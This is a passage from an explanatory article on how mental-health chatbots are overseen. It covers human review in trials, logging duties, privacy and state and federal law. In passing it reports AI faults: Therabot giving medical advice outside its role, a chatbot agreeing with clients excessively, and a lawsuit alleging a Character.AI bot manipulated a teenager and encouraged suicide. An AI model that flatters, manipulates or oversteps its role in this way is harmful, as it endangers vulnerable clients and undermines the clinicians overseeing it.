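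The clinic also has to decide what its clients can use in the meantime. Liu and colleagues list closer human oversight, limited use and complete withdrawal as options, and warn that excluding a group can leave it with worse care. Barring all trauma clients from the chatbot could take away the only support some of them have between appointments, so the clinic switches off only the eyes-closed exercises. The clinic and the vendor also agree in advance on a hard stop. If clinicians find more than two unsuitable exercises in the next 50 conversations labeled as possible dissociation, the vendor will switch off all exercises for that label.

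### Telling the client

English health organizations must be open with patients when an incident causes moderate or greater harm, an obligation called the duty of candor. A therapist has good reason to explain smaller errors too, because a client who gets no explanation may think they did the exercise badly. NHS guidance also expects services to treat the people affected with compassion and involve them in the investigation, according to MDDUS's *NHS to move away from blame culture in patient safety incidents*.

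The therapist in this case might say, "You told the chatbot that breathing made things worse, and it should have asked you about that. It had no category for feeling unreal, so it treated you as mildly anxious and picked an exercise that didn't suit you. I'm sorry. You did nothing wrong by trying it. We don't know yet why it overlooked what you wrote. It now asks before it suggests anything, and we're still checking how well that works."

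The client can then decide whether to use the chatbot again, whether to have the exercises switched back on, and what should replace the old memory item. The therapist also goes through the timeline with the client. If the client remembers something differently, the safety lead adds their account as a new entry.

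## How has human review worked in trials and services?

Published accounts of real reviews are far less detailed than the invented body scan case. The broadest survey is *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a May 2026 scoping review (one that maps what studies have reported). It covers 21 generative chatbots tested in 11 countries. People monitored seven of the chatbots in some way during use, ranging from therapists who controlled the whole session to researchers who only stayed in touch with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

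Only two of the 21 studies, the trials of the chatbots Therabot and Woebot, had a formal process for recording adverse events, meaning harmful developments during use. None defined what counts as an adverse event for a chatbot that writes its own replies, so accounts of the same trial can conflict. The scoping review lists inappropriate medical advice among Therabot's adverse events, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a report on a student therapy chatbot, describes the Therabot trial as having none. A clinic that reads "no adverse events" in a vendor's brochure should ask what the vendor counts as an adverse event.

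The arrangements differ most in how soon somebody reads the conversation:

| Chatbot | What people read | Who read it, and when | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Every message | Trained staff, after sending, often within an hour | 15 interventions over safety, 13 corrections of replies |
| Woebot, generative version | All 2,207 generated replies | Two reviewers per reply, after the trial | No broken rules, four undesired replies |
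| Limbic Care | Conversations and the output of safety programs | The company's research team, at unstated intervals | Continuing changes to the safety programs |
| Clare | Flagged content and anonymized transcripts | Moderators for flags, two researchers twice a week for transcripts | Refinements to the system, no error rates |
| Emohaa | Conversations and flagged content | Moderators | No figures in the scoping review |
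| VCounselor | Replies | Trained counselors, live | No figures in the scoping review |

### Reading every reply

Therabot is a chatbot from Dartmouth College based on cognitive behavioral therapy. Its trial enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and 106 of them received the chatbot immediately. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, staff reviewed all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They could correct bad advice only once the participant had received it.

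In Pushkin's interview *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the psychologists behind Therabot, said he read every message to and from the chatbot during the first half of the trial, nearly always within about an hour. Other team members were also reading messages. Participants wrote at all hours, and Jacobson got little sleep. An hour is soon enough to call a client who has received bad advice, but the client in the body scan case had tried the exercise and given up within nine minutes.

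The reading revealed that when several participants described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection and asked how to treat it, Therabot gave medical advice instead of sending them to a doctor. The team hadn't expected this fault. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable but outside the chatbot's role, and the team contacted these participants to recommend that they see a physician.

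Staff also followed up when Therabot's crisis classifier detected a risk. According to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, a button linking to emergency services and helplines flashed on the screen, and a staff member called or texted the participant. The chatbot kept talking even if the participant refused the call. Jacobson told Hepburn that the classifier sometimes reacted to people who mentioned death but did not intend to act on it.

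Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so if each message got one reply, the 106 people in the first group would have received about 27,500 replies. Thirteen corrections would then be about one per 2,100 replies. This rate counts staff decisions to step in rather than misreadings, and a reply that misjudged someone's mood without giving dangerous advice might never have led to a call.

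Woebot Health used a slower method for a version of Woebot that used a language model to write some of its text. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, gave 81 adults this version and 79 a scripted one for two weeks in late 2023. Afterwards, two team members read each generated reply, and the lead investigator settled any disagreement. A reply failed if it gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language, or answered an off-topic question. The researchers reported that no replies failed.

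The four undesired replies broke none of those rules. Three were in Spanish, all to one user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they felt "hungover". Woebot answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which the user hadn't mentioned. This small misreading passed because no rule required a reply to fit what the user meant.

The same trial contains a better measure of misreadings. Woebot summed up the user's problem and asked whether it had understood correctly. Users confirmed the summary in 286 of 292 cases (98 percent) with the generative version and in 178 of 258 (69 percent) with the scripted one. A chatbot that asks this question creates a record of its misreadings, often with the client's correction attached. These figures probably overstate how well Woebot understood, because some clients will agree just to move on.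 In one example that the researchers class as accurate, the user answered "pretty much". All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, and the language models they used are now several generations old.

Live supervision lets a professional step in during the conversation. Trained counselors watched VCounselor's replies throughout a one-session experiment. In ExpandXR, an augmented reality treatment for first responders with post-traumatic stress, therapists observed the AI characters and could stop the scene. Both arrangements require a professional's attention for as long as the client is using the system. That may be worthwhile for exposure therapy, where a therapist would be present anyway, but it defeats the purpose of a chatbot meant for use between appointments.

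### Reading flags and samples

Secondary accounts can overstate how much clinicians read. In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025) followed 244 patients in group therapy in England's health service, 150 of whom chose to use Limbic Care between sessions. Machine-learning programs monitored every conversation, and the company's research team monitored both the conversations and the programs. A trained clinician supervised each patient's treatment, but that doesn't necessarily include reading chats. The scoping review, however, reports that clinicians monitored the conversations. A clinic should therefore ask a vendor for the job title of the person who reads them.

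Limbic has also tested the app with no clinician involved. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 adults to the app or a digital workbook for six weeks. Automated safety programs checked the app's input and output. The groups didn't differ in adverse events or in improvement in anxiety and depression.

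This trial is the best evidence here that a chatbot can run without people reading along, but it excluded people who reported a risk of harming themselves or others, and most of the researchers worked for Limbic. It was also too small to detect rare harm. If the app seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 322 would include no such case about 72 percent of the time.

Human review of Clare, a voice and text chatbot from a Berlin company, combined flags with scheduled reading. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) explain in their first study, *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, that its filter was designed to flag too much and that human moderators checked what it flagged. This check mattered because Clare blocked users after detecting severe distress, so a false alarm could cut someone off from support.

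Their follow-up, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (2026), adds that no clinician monitored conversations in real time. Two researchers read anonymized transcripts twice a week, looking for missed risks and clinically wrong replies. If they read on Mondays and Thursdays, a bad reply sent on Thursday evening would go unread until Monday. Anonymizing the transcripts protected users but could also make it hard to reach someone who had received a bad reply. The researchers didn't measure how many risks the system missed or how many alarms were false, so the study doesn't show whether reading twice a week was enough.

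Staff can review alerts quickly on a small scale. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot in which 8 percent of participants triggered an alert, staff reviewed every alert within two hours. In the student therapy pilot, therapists could monitor the exchanges and would have received an alert about harmful content, but none came. That may mean nothing went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the alert would have worked. The team could have checked this by sending a test message every week.

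### What a company reports about its own service

Citt.ai sells software that lets clients chat with an AI between therapy appointments. The company says on its website, under *Trust & Safety*, that software checks every client message for risk before the AI replies and alerts therapists if the risk is urgent. Therapists read the other conversations on their own schedule and don't have to monitor them around the clock. The company says it also logs important safety events and clinical actions with the time, user and context.

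Under this arrangement, a misreading that involves no urgent risk goes unreviewed until the therapist chooses to look. Citt.ai still holds the therapist or clinic responsible for reviewing the AI's interactions. A therapist who signs up should decide how often to review them and tell clients.

Citt.ai's published results are hard to assess. For a safety check on October 26, 2026, the company reports "target met" or "within target" but not the rates themselves. In August 2026, its clinical adviser rated 15 simulated conversations. All met the critical criteria on harm. The more serious remaining problems were crisis resources that didn't suit the client's location and the pacing of empathy. The company calls this a small pilot and claims no certification from it. It doesn't state on the page whether its logs include the full prompt or drafts that the client never saw, which a therapist would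 need to reconstruct a reply.

None of the trials and services described here has published a full account of how a misreading happened, from the client's message through the state estimate and the prompt to the reply. Grow Therapy came closest when it described tracing its chatbot's excessive agreement to the chatbot's memory, but its account includes no logs or test results. Therapists who want to learn from other services' mistakes therefore have little to study beyond researchers' examples.

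### Saved chats in lawsuits

Lawsuits over general-purpose chatbots show how much depends on records beyond the chat. After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, a lawsuit against Character Technologies, its founders and Google claimed that a Character.AI chatbot had emotionally manipulated him and encouraged suicide. In May 2025, the judge rejected the defendants' argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. As Hepburn reports it, the ruling did not address whether the messages had caused the death.

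A complete saved chat can show what each side wrote, in what order, and whether the chatbot offered help after a mention of suicide. It can't prove on its own that the chatbot caused a death, because it records only part of the person's life. A therapist also can't tell from it why the chatbot wrote what it did.

A saved chat doesn't show why a safety notice is missing. Hepburn typed a sentence about feeling overwhelmed and "not wanting to be here" into several chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude gave crisis resources and asked a follow-up question, but Character.AI showed no notice, apparently because its safeguard reacted to particular words rather than meaning. The saved chat would look the same if the safeguard had crashed or been switched off, so reviewers would need the company's internal log to find the cause.

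Character.AI introduced stricter safeguards after the lawsuit, so later tests of the product may not show how it responded to Setzer. A counseling service that changes its chatbot after a complaint creates the same problem unless it first saves the old configuration.

### How reviewers go wrong

A reviewer may still miss the fault in a conversation. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. A clinician may read a transcript less carefully if "no risk found" appears above it. The MIND dashboard study reported signs of such overtrust but didn't measure how many errors the clinicians accepted.

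A service could measure this with its own staff by adding 40 conversations with known faults to their normal queue and hiding the monitor's "no flag" label on half of them. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of the 20 faults when the label is hidden but only 8 of 20 when they can see it. A sample this small leaves some doubt, but the service would have good reason to hide the label until reviewers have decided.

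A service can also use the planted faults to correct its count of real ones. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the planted faults and find seven real faults in the same period, the true number of real faults is probably closer to 10 (7 / 0.70). With only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could be between 48 and 85 percent, so the estimate ranges from about 8 to 15 real faults.

Transcripts also limit what even an attentive reviewer can notice. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience, told Valley News (2026) that a chatbot responds only to language and can't read a person's behavior or emotional reactions. A reviewer who has only the transcript can't read them either.

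Alert fatigue is the other common problem. People who receive mostly false alarms start to dismiss alerts quickly or open them late. Citt.ai's targets show how easily this could happen. The company aims to catch 95 percent of urgent messages in its tests and to flag no more than 5 percent of safe ones, which sounds strict. But suppose a clinic has 50 clients who use the chatbot as much as Therabot's participants did, about 65 messages a week each:

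Messages per week = 50 × 65 = 3,250

False alerts at 5 percent ≈ 162

If three of the 3,250 messages were urgent and the software caught all of them, fewer than 2 percent of the alerts would be correct, and the clinician would receive about 23 false alerts a day. The test messages may be harder than ordinary ones, so the real false-alert rate could be much lower. Citt.ai also records weaker signs of concern without treating each one as an emergency, which should reduce interruptions. A clinic should still ask for the number of alerts per client per week, because the percentage of messages flagged doesn't show the clinician's workload.

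### The hours that reading takes

According to Dartmouth's summary of *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, participants used Therabot on an average of 24 days over four weeks, for a total of 6.18 hours. At that rate, the same 50 clients would have 300 conversations a week, or six each, totaling about 77 hours.

Reading a conversation takes less time than having it. If a client's message has 20 words, a reply has 60, and a careful reader manages 200 words a minute, each conversation takes a little over four minutes to read, or six with time to note a decision. For flagged conversations, this estimate assumes that 8 percent of clients trigger one alert every week, which is cautious because 8 percent was the figure for the whole wellness chatbot pilot. It allows 20 minutes for each flagged conversation because the reviewer will want to read earlier conversations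 and may need to call someone.

| Arrangement | Conversations per week | Minutes each | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| Flagged conversations only | 4 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Random 2 percent sample | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |

Reading everything for 50 clients would take most of a full-time job, but the time depends heavily on how much clients write. At least one Therabot participant was active on 60 days, more than four weeks allows, so the averages probably include later use and the weekly load may be as little as half that estimate. Clare's users sent only about ten messages in their first week and fewer afterwards. At that rate, reading 50 clients' written messages would take about five hours a week, plus time for the transcripts of their phone calls.

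The flagged-only figure depends on false alarms. With 162 false alerts a week, even two minutes on each would add 5.4 hours.

Keeping staff available to review messages quickly can cost more than the reading itself. Reading every message within an hour, as Jacobson tried to do, requires someone on duty day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, even if they spend most of the time waiting. A large service can spread that cost over many clients, but a small clinic can't.

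### Full review and its critics

The best argument for reading everything is the medical advice in the Therabot trial. The team had spent two years on safety and still hadn't foreseen it, so a monitor that looked only for expected faults might have missed it too. A small sample would probably have missed it as well. If 13 of 27,500 replies needed correction, the chance that a random 2 percent sample includes at least one of them is

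1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 0.23

or 23 percent. Full review also protects the individual client. A sample can reveal that a chatbot sometimes gives bad advice, but it won't help the person whose conversation nobody read.

The scoping review argues, however, that reading every interaction is unlikely to work outside trials, and recommends programs that select conversations for human attention. This hasn't been tested with Therabot, which Dartmouth still used only in approved studies as of August 2026, Valley News reported. Vermont requires stricter review than Therabot's trial did. Under a law signed in June 2026, a licensed professional must check any AI-written mental health advice before the patient sees it, according to the same newspaper. Review before sending prevents harm that a later phone call can only limit, but the client has to wait for an answer.

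Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, argue for looser oversight, in which a qualified clinician or care coordinator remains responsible for the patient and the AI makes no clinically important decision alone, but nobody has to watch every exchange. If a patient uses the AI between appointments, for instance, the therapist could read a structured summary before each session.

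This would save most of the 30 hours, but someone must know in advance which decisions are important. Suggesting a body scan looks routine until the client says that breathing exercises make things worse. The summary may also leave out the words that matter, as it did in that case. Kabrel and colleagues themselves warn that the work may move from clinicians to coordinators, who are often already overstretched and poorly paid.

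A clinic could read every conversation for a few weeks after a launch or a major update, when unexpected faults are most likely, and afterwards read everything only during each new client's first week. If four of the 50 clients are new in a given week, a reviewer would read 24 conversations for them, which takes 2.4 hours. With the flagged conversations and the random sample, the total is about 4.3 hours a week. The clinic would need to schedule that time, since a therapist with a full day of appointments is unlikely to find it between them.

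## What does the law require to be recorded, and who may read it?

Vermont's law specifies who must check a chatbot's advice but not what the service must log, and most laws on AI in therapy have the same gap. Duties to keep records come mainly from AI law, medical-device law and rules on health data security. Privacy law then limits who may read those records and how long anyone may keep them. Storing every prompt for 20 years would give a clinic good evidence for a review but could break European data protection law.

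### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. The article lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a counseling service would have to work out for itself that its log needs the state estimate or the unfiltered draft.

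Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that sells the finished chatbot, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, here the clinic. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. The supplier of the underlying language model is probably not bound by this minimum unless it also sells the chatbot, so the provider can't count on the supplier to have a copy.

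Article 14 of the Act requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the clinic to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to read every conversation.

A counseling chatbot can count as high-risk in two main ways:

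- It is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment. This depends on the maker's stated purpose and the device's risk class. A chatbot sold to treat depression could qualify, while one sold for general wellness usually wouldn't.
- It infers emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice. A state estimate based only on typed words doesn't meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition, so the label "low motivation" could have a different legal status in a spoken chatbot than in a written one.

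These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including emotion recognition, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data protection law already applies to every counseling chatbot that handles clients' data in the EU.

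### HIPAA and the apps outside it

The main US federal law on health information is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Security Rule requires "audit controls", tools that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. Organizations must also review these records regularly and keep required documentation for six years. The rule is unclear about whether every raw activity log counts as documentation, so some organizations keep the logs for six years to be safe.

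These controls are meant to show who opened, changed or copied a client's file, while the audit trail a therapist needs has a different purpose. HIPAA doesn't require a record of the prompt, the classifier score or the rejected draft, so a clinic could comply fully and still be unable to tell why the chatbot suggested a body scan.

HIPAA covers health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who bill electronically, but not most consumer apps (Moen, 2026, *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, a page published by an app company). If a clinic covered by HIPAA gives clients a chatbot, the vendor normally becomes the clinic's "business associate" and needs a contract that limits what it does with the data. If a client downloads the same chatbot privately, HIPAA usually doesn't apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against the company, and its Health Breach Notification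 Rule covers many health apps. That rule requires companies to report breaches, but not to keep a log from which anyone could reconstruct a chatbot's reply.

### State laws on AI in therapy

State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, 2026). The laws on therapy mostly build on the states' power to license professionals. Illinois and Nevada passed theirs in 2025 (MultiState, *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*). Colorado and Maine followed in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*), as did Rhode Island (Orrick, *Rhode Island*).

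| State | Main restriction | What it requires of a licensed professional |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states | Review and approve any treatment plan or recommendation that AI writes |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of mental health care | Use AI only for administrative support, and check its output |
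| Utah | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and suppliers may not sell clients' data | No review of individual replies |
| Maine | Nobody may offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | Provide the therapy |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots are illegal | Observe limits on using AI in their own practice |
| Vermont | Companies may not offer mental health services through AI alone, except in approved studies | Review and approve the services first |
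| Rhode Island | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients | Give notice and get consent before certain supporting uses |

Illinois's ban on detecting mental states with AI could discourage services from keeping the records that make misreadings easier to find. A log entry such as "state: low motivation" records something close to what the law forbids a therapist to let AI do, so it could become evidence of a violation. A chatbot without written labels would leave no such entry, although its language model may be making the same inference.

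Vermont's law comes closest to requiring review. As Digital Health Insights quotes it, a professional may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA after the professional "first reviews and approves any mental health services". That phrase alone doesn't settle whether the professional must approve a service before clients use it or approve each reply, which would be far more work. The stakes for the therapist are high because the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) also amends the state's list of unprofessional conduct. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* also puts that state's limits into licensing law.

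Utah chose to require disclosure rather than ban counseling chatbots. Its 2025 law gives a chatbot's supplier a defense against certain claims if the supplier files a safety policy, follows it, and keeps documentation of the model, its training data and how it handles users' data. The policy must also explain how licensed therapists take part in development and review. The defense does not depend on keeping records of each conversation.

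Lists of "bans" need checking against the statutes. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, but MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes much narrower laws in Tennessee and Idaho, which stop chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Accounts of Rhode Island's law also disagree on dates. Orrick lists it under June 22, 2026, while Digital Health Insights gives January 2027.

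### What the FDA has discussed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat disease. In November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee discussed creating a plan to give prescribers information about patients' use of the chatbot. Data collected after release might include engagement, adherence and symptoms.

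A prescriber could receive all of that and still miss a misreading. In the body scan case, the figures would show an engaged client who completed part of an exercise. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the committee also wanted clear ways for clinicians and patients to report adverse events. Such a report would start a review, but the reviewers would still need the log.

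The FDA followed with a discussion paper on August 18, 2026. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, reports three proposals for monitoring after release: repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before and has been reluctant to make it.

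According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to unannounced updates to a third-party model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Such updates can also make a replay less reliable.

The paper imposes no duties. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by early November.

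The FDA had not authorized any mental health chatbot as of November 20, 2026, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have a designation for faster review, but GAO points out that this doesn't guarantee authorization.

But a chatbot can be in supervised use without authorization. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that an FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket requirements. Limbic is participating with an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone. A therapist who hears that a product is "in an FDA program" should ask whether the agency has authorized it.

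### The United Kingdom's safety rules

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to a chatbot if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat an illness. The manufacturer must monitor the chatbot after release and report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

England's health service adds two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Each maker and organization must appoint a qualified clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log, which lists the foreseen ways the software could harm someone and what reduces each risk. One entry would be "Chatbot offers a body-focused exercise to a client who feels unreal." The log doesn't contain conversations, but the safety officer needs evidence from them to tell whether the safeguards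 work. After the body scan case, the reviewers would add the missing label as a hazard and attach the results of the 120 test conversations.

Retention periods can be much longer than the AI Act's six months. For mental health records, the health service's records code sets a retention period of 20 years after the patient's last contact. A chatbot transcript that a therapist files in the client's record would probably be kept as long, but a prompt log held by the vendor might not be part of that record.

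### Consent and access within the service

HIPAA lets providers use health information for treatment without asking for separate permission each time, so a therapist preparing for a session may be allowed to read a clinic chatbot's transcript even if the client never expected it. For most other purposes, providers must limit access to the minimum necessary. An engineer investigating a slow response, for example, should normally see only the technical fields.

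Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a service needs special justification to use health data, such as explicit consent or the provision of care by people bound by professional secrecy. The UK has kept very similar rules. The justification has to match what the service does with the record, so consent to an exercise app doesn't automatically let a vendor's product team read transcripts.

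A useful consent form would state whether the therapist can read everything or only flagged messages, how soon anyone will look, who at the company can open the conversation, and whether the client can switch this access off. A sentence such as "your data may be reviewed for quality purposes" leaves all of this out. The client also needs a reminder inside the chatbot, because few people writing at night will remember a form from months ago.

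### Psychotherapy notes and the client's own access

Chatbot transcripts probably don't qualify for the special protection US law gives to psychotherapy notes, though vendors may suggest they do. HIPAA defines these notes as a mental health professional's own notes on what was said in a counseling session, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. Software, not a professional, produces the transcripts. The definition also excludes summaries of symptoms, diagnosis and progress, which many dashboards show. A therapist's private notes on a flagged conversation are more likely to qualify, provided the therapist keeps them separate.

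Most disclosures of psychotherapy notes require the client's written authorization, but HIPAA gives the client no right to see them. Ordinary records have less protection against disclosure, and the client has a right to request a copy of those a provider uses to make decisions about the client. If a therapist read the transcript and changed the treatment, this right very likely covers the transcript. It may not cover random seeds and server delays that only an engineer saw.

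A new federal rule cuts the deadline for answering American clients' requests for copies of their records from 30 days to 15 calendar days and makes access through portals and apps free, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and Gayed says providers must comply by July 19, 2027. Transfers to personal health apps will also be free, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. A client who sends a counseling transcript to a consumer app this way may be moving it out of HIPAA's protection.

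The GDPR gives clients broader access because it covers personal data in general, including opinions and inferences about a person. A client could probably obtain the label "low motivation" as well as the transcript, normally within a month. A clinic should be ready to explain such labels, since a client who reads "hopelessness 4/5" without context may be hurt.

HIPAA lets clients request corrections to their records but gives them no general right to erasure. The GDPR does give that right, with exceptions that include legal duties to keep records and legal claims. Storing the text separately from the hash chain makes erasure possible, but the clinic still has to decide whether an exception applies. It should also tell a client who is complaining about a misreading that erasing the conversation could destroy the best evidence for the complaint.

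### Transcripts in court

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized a privilege in federal courts that protects confidential communications between a patient and a licensed psychotherapist. The decision predates counseling chatbots. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot supervised by a therapist is part of the treatment, but the argument would be much weaker for an app that the client chose alone. Therapists shouldn't promise clients that chatbot conversations are privileged.

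HIPAA permits disclosure in response to a court order, and some app companies fall outside its scope. A court can also override deletion. In 2025, the judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones erased by users who weren't parties to the case. A privacy policy that promises deletion after 30 days therefore needs an exception for legal orders.

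A US law from 2005 protects certain analyses that providers prepare for approved patient safety organizations, so that staff can discuss errors frankly. This protection can cover a clinic's review of a conversation but not the original medical record, so the clinic can't hide a transcript by attaching it to a safety report. A clinic that wants the protection has to set up the process before the incident.

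### Reuse of transcripts for training

Vendors may want transcripts for training models, a purpose unrelated to the client's care. Nicholas Jacobson told the FDA's committee that the Therabot team never trained its model on the messages it monitored for safety. Safety monitoring and model training need separate permission, because a client may welcome monitoring but still object to training.

HIPAA lets a business associate use health information only as its contract and the law allow. It doesn't restrict properly de-identified data, and contracts often permit de-identification. But counseling conversations are hard to de-identify. If a client describes a rift with a sister, the sister may still recognize the account after names and dates are removed. Deleting a transcript also doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

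Outside HIPAA, protection depends more on enforcement and on which state's law applies. Moen lists FTC orders against the therapy company BetterHelp, the telehealth company Cerebral and the drug-price service GoodRx over their handling of health data. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* that members of Congress proposed a ban in June 2026 on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban wouldn't necessarily stop a company from training its own model on the same conversations. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, mentions limiting how chatbots process user data as a separate option for Congress.

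### Do clients disclose less when a therapist can read along?

Some people tell a chatbot things they hide from their therapist. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. Nobody can know whether a therapist with access to her messages would have helped her, or whether she would have written them if she had known a therapist could read them.

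An experiment offers some evidence that people are more guarded when they think a person is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had adults talk to a virtual interviewer, telling some that a person was controlling it and others that it ran automatically. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing, tried less to make a good impression and showed sadness more intensely. But they were research volunteers, and the imagined person was a stranger operating the interviewer live. Clients whose own therapist will read the conversation two days later might hold back more because the relationship matters to them, or less because they already trust the therapist.

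There is less evidence from care itself. The two patients already mentioned reacted in opposite ways, one switching to a private browser and the other wanting a care provider to read along. Grow Therapy's experience shows that people will use a chatbot whose conversations therapists can open, but usage figures can't show what clients left out.

Even a drop in disclosure wouldn't settle whether therapists should have access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 clients with suicidal thoughts would mention them to a private chatbot, but only 45 would if their therapist could read along. If a monitor caught 90 percent of these disclosures, therapists would learn about roughly 40 clients (45 × 0.90), compared with none with a private chatbot. But 15 clients would lose the chance to get crisis resources from the chatbot. Which arrangement is safer depends on how much a therapist's knowledge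 helps those 40 and how well the chatbot would have responded to the 15.

A service could compromise by letting therapists see only flagged passages, or by letting clients mark a conversation as private unless the monitor detects danger. Clients would have to know the rule in advance, because a secret exception would probably do the most damage to trust once someone discovered it.

### How much should a service keep?

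The GDPR requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. These rules can allow full logging if the purpose is to investigate misreadings, because a reviewer needs the exact prompt, rather than a summary, to run a counterfactual test. It is harder to decide how long that purpose lasts and who needs access.

A service can base the answer partly on its own complaints. If 95 of the last 100 arrived within 90 days of the conversation, keeping full prompts for six months would cover nearly all of them. Keeping them for ten years would help with very few more, while a data breach at any time in those years would expose every client's conversations. A service could then set different periods for different material:

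| Material | Who can open it | Possible period |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation as the client saw it | Client, therapist | As long as the rest of the clinical record, if it belongs there |
| Full prompts, memory items and rejected drafts | Safety lead, and the vendor's engineer during a review | Six months, or until an open review ends |
| Model versions, instruction sets and approvals, without clients' data | Vendor, safety lead | As long as the product is in use, and several years afterwards |
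| Record of who opened what | Privacy officer, and the client on request | Six years |

These periods are a starting point, and local law may require others. The second row is the most likely to cause disagreement, because a privacy officer will want a shorter period and an engineer will want a longer one. The client has reasons to want either, since the prompt that exposes their private life may also be the only proof that the chatbot disregarded what they wrote. Removing the text doesn't make the rest of the log harmless, because a risk score is still health data as long as someone can link it to the client.

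### Who answers for an unread flag?

At the FDA committee's meeting, committee member Dr. Clarkson asked whether developers, clinicians or patients would be responsible once such tools reach the market, and said accountability was poorly defined. Jacobson answered that developers should carry the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that the organizations that deploy a tool currently usually bear the liability, because technology companies have nothing like a malpractice system.

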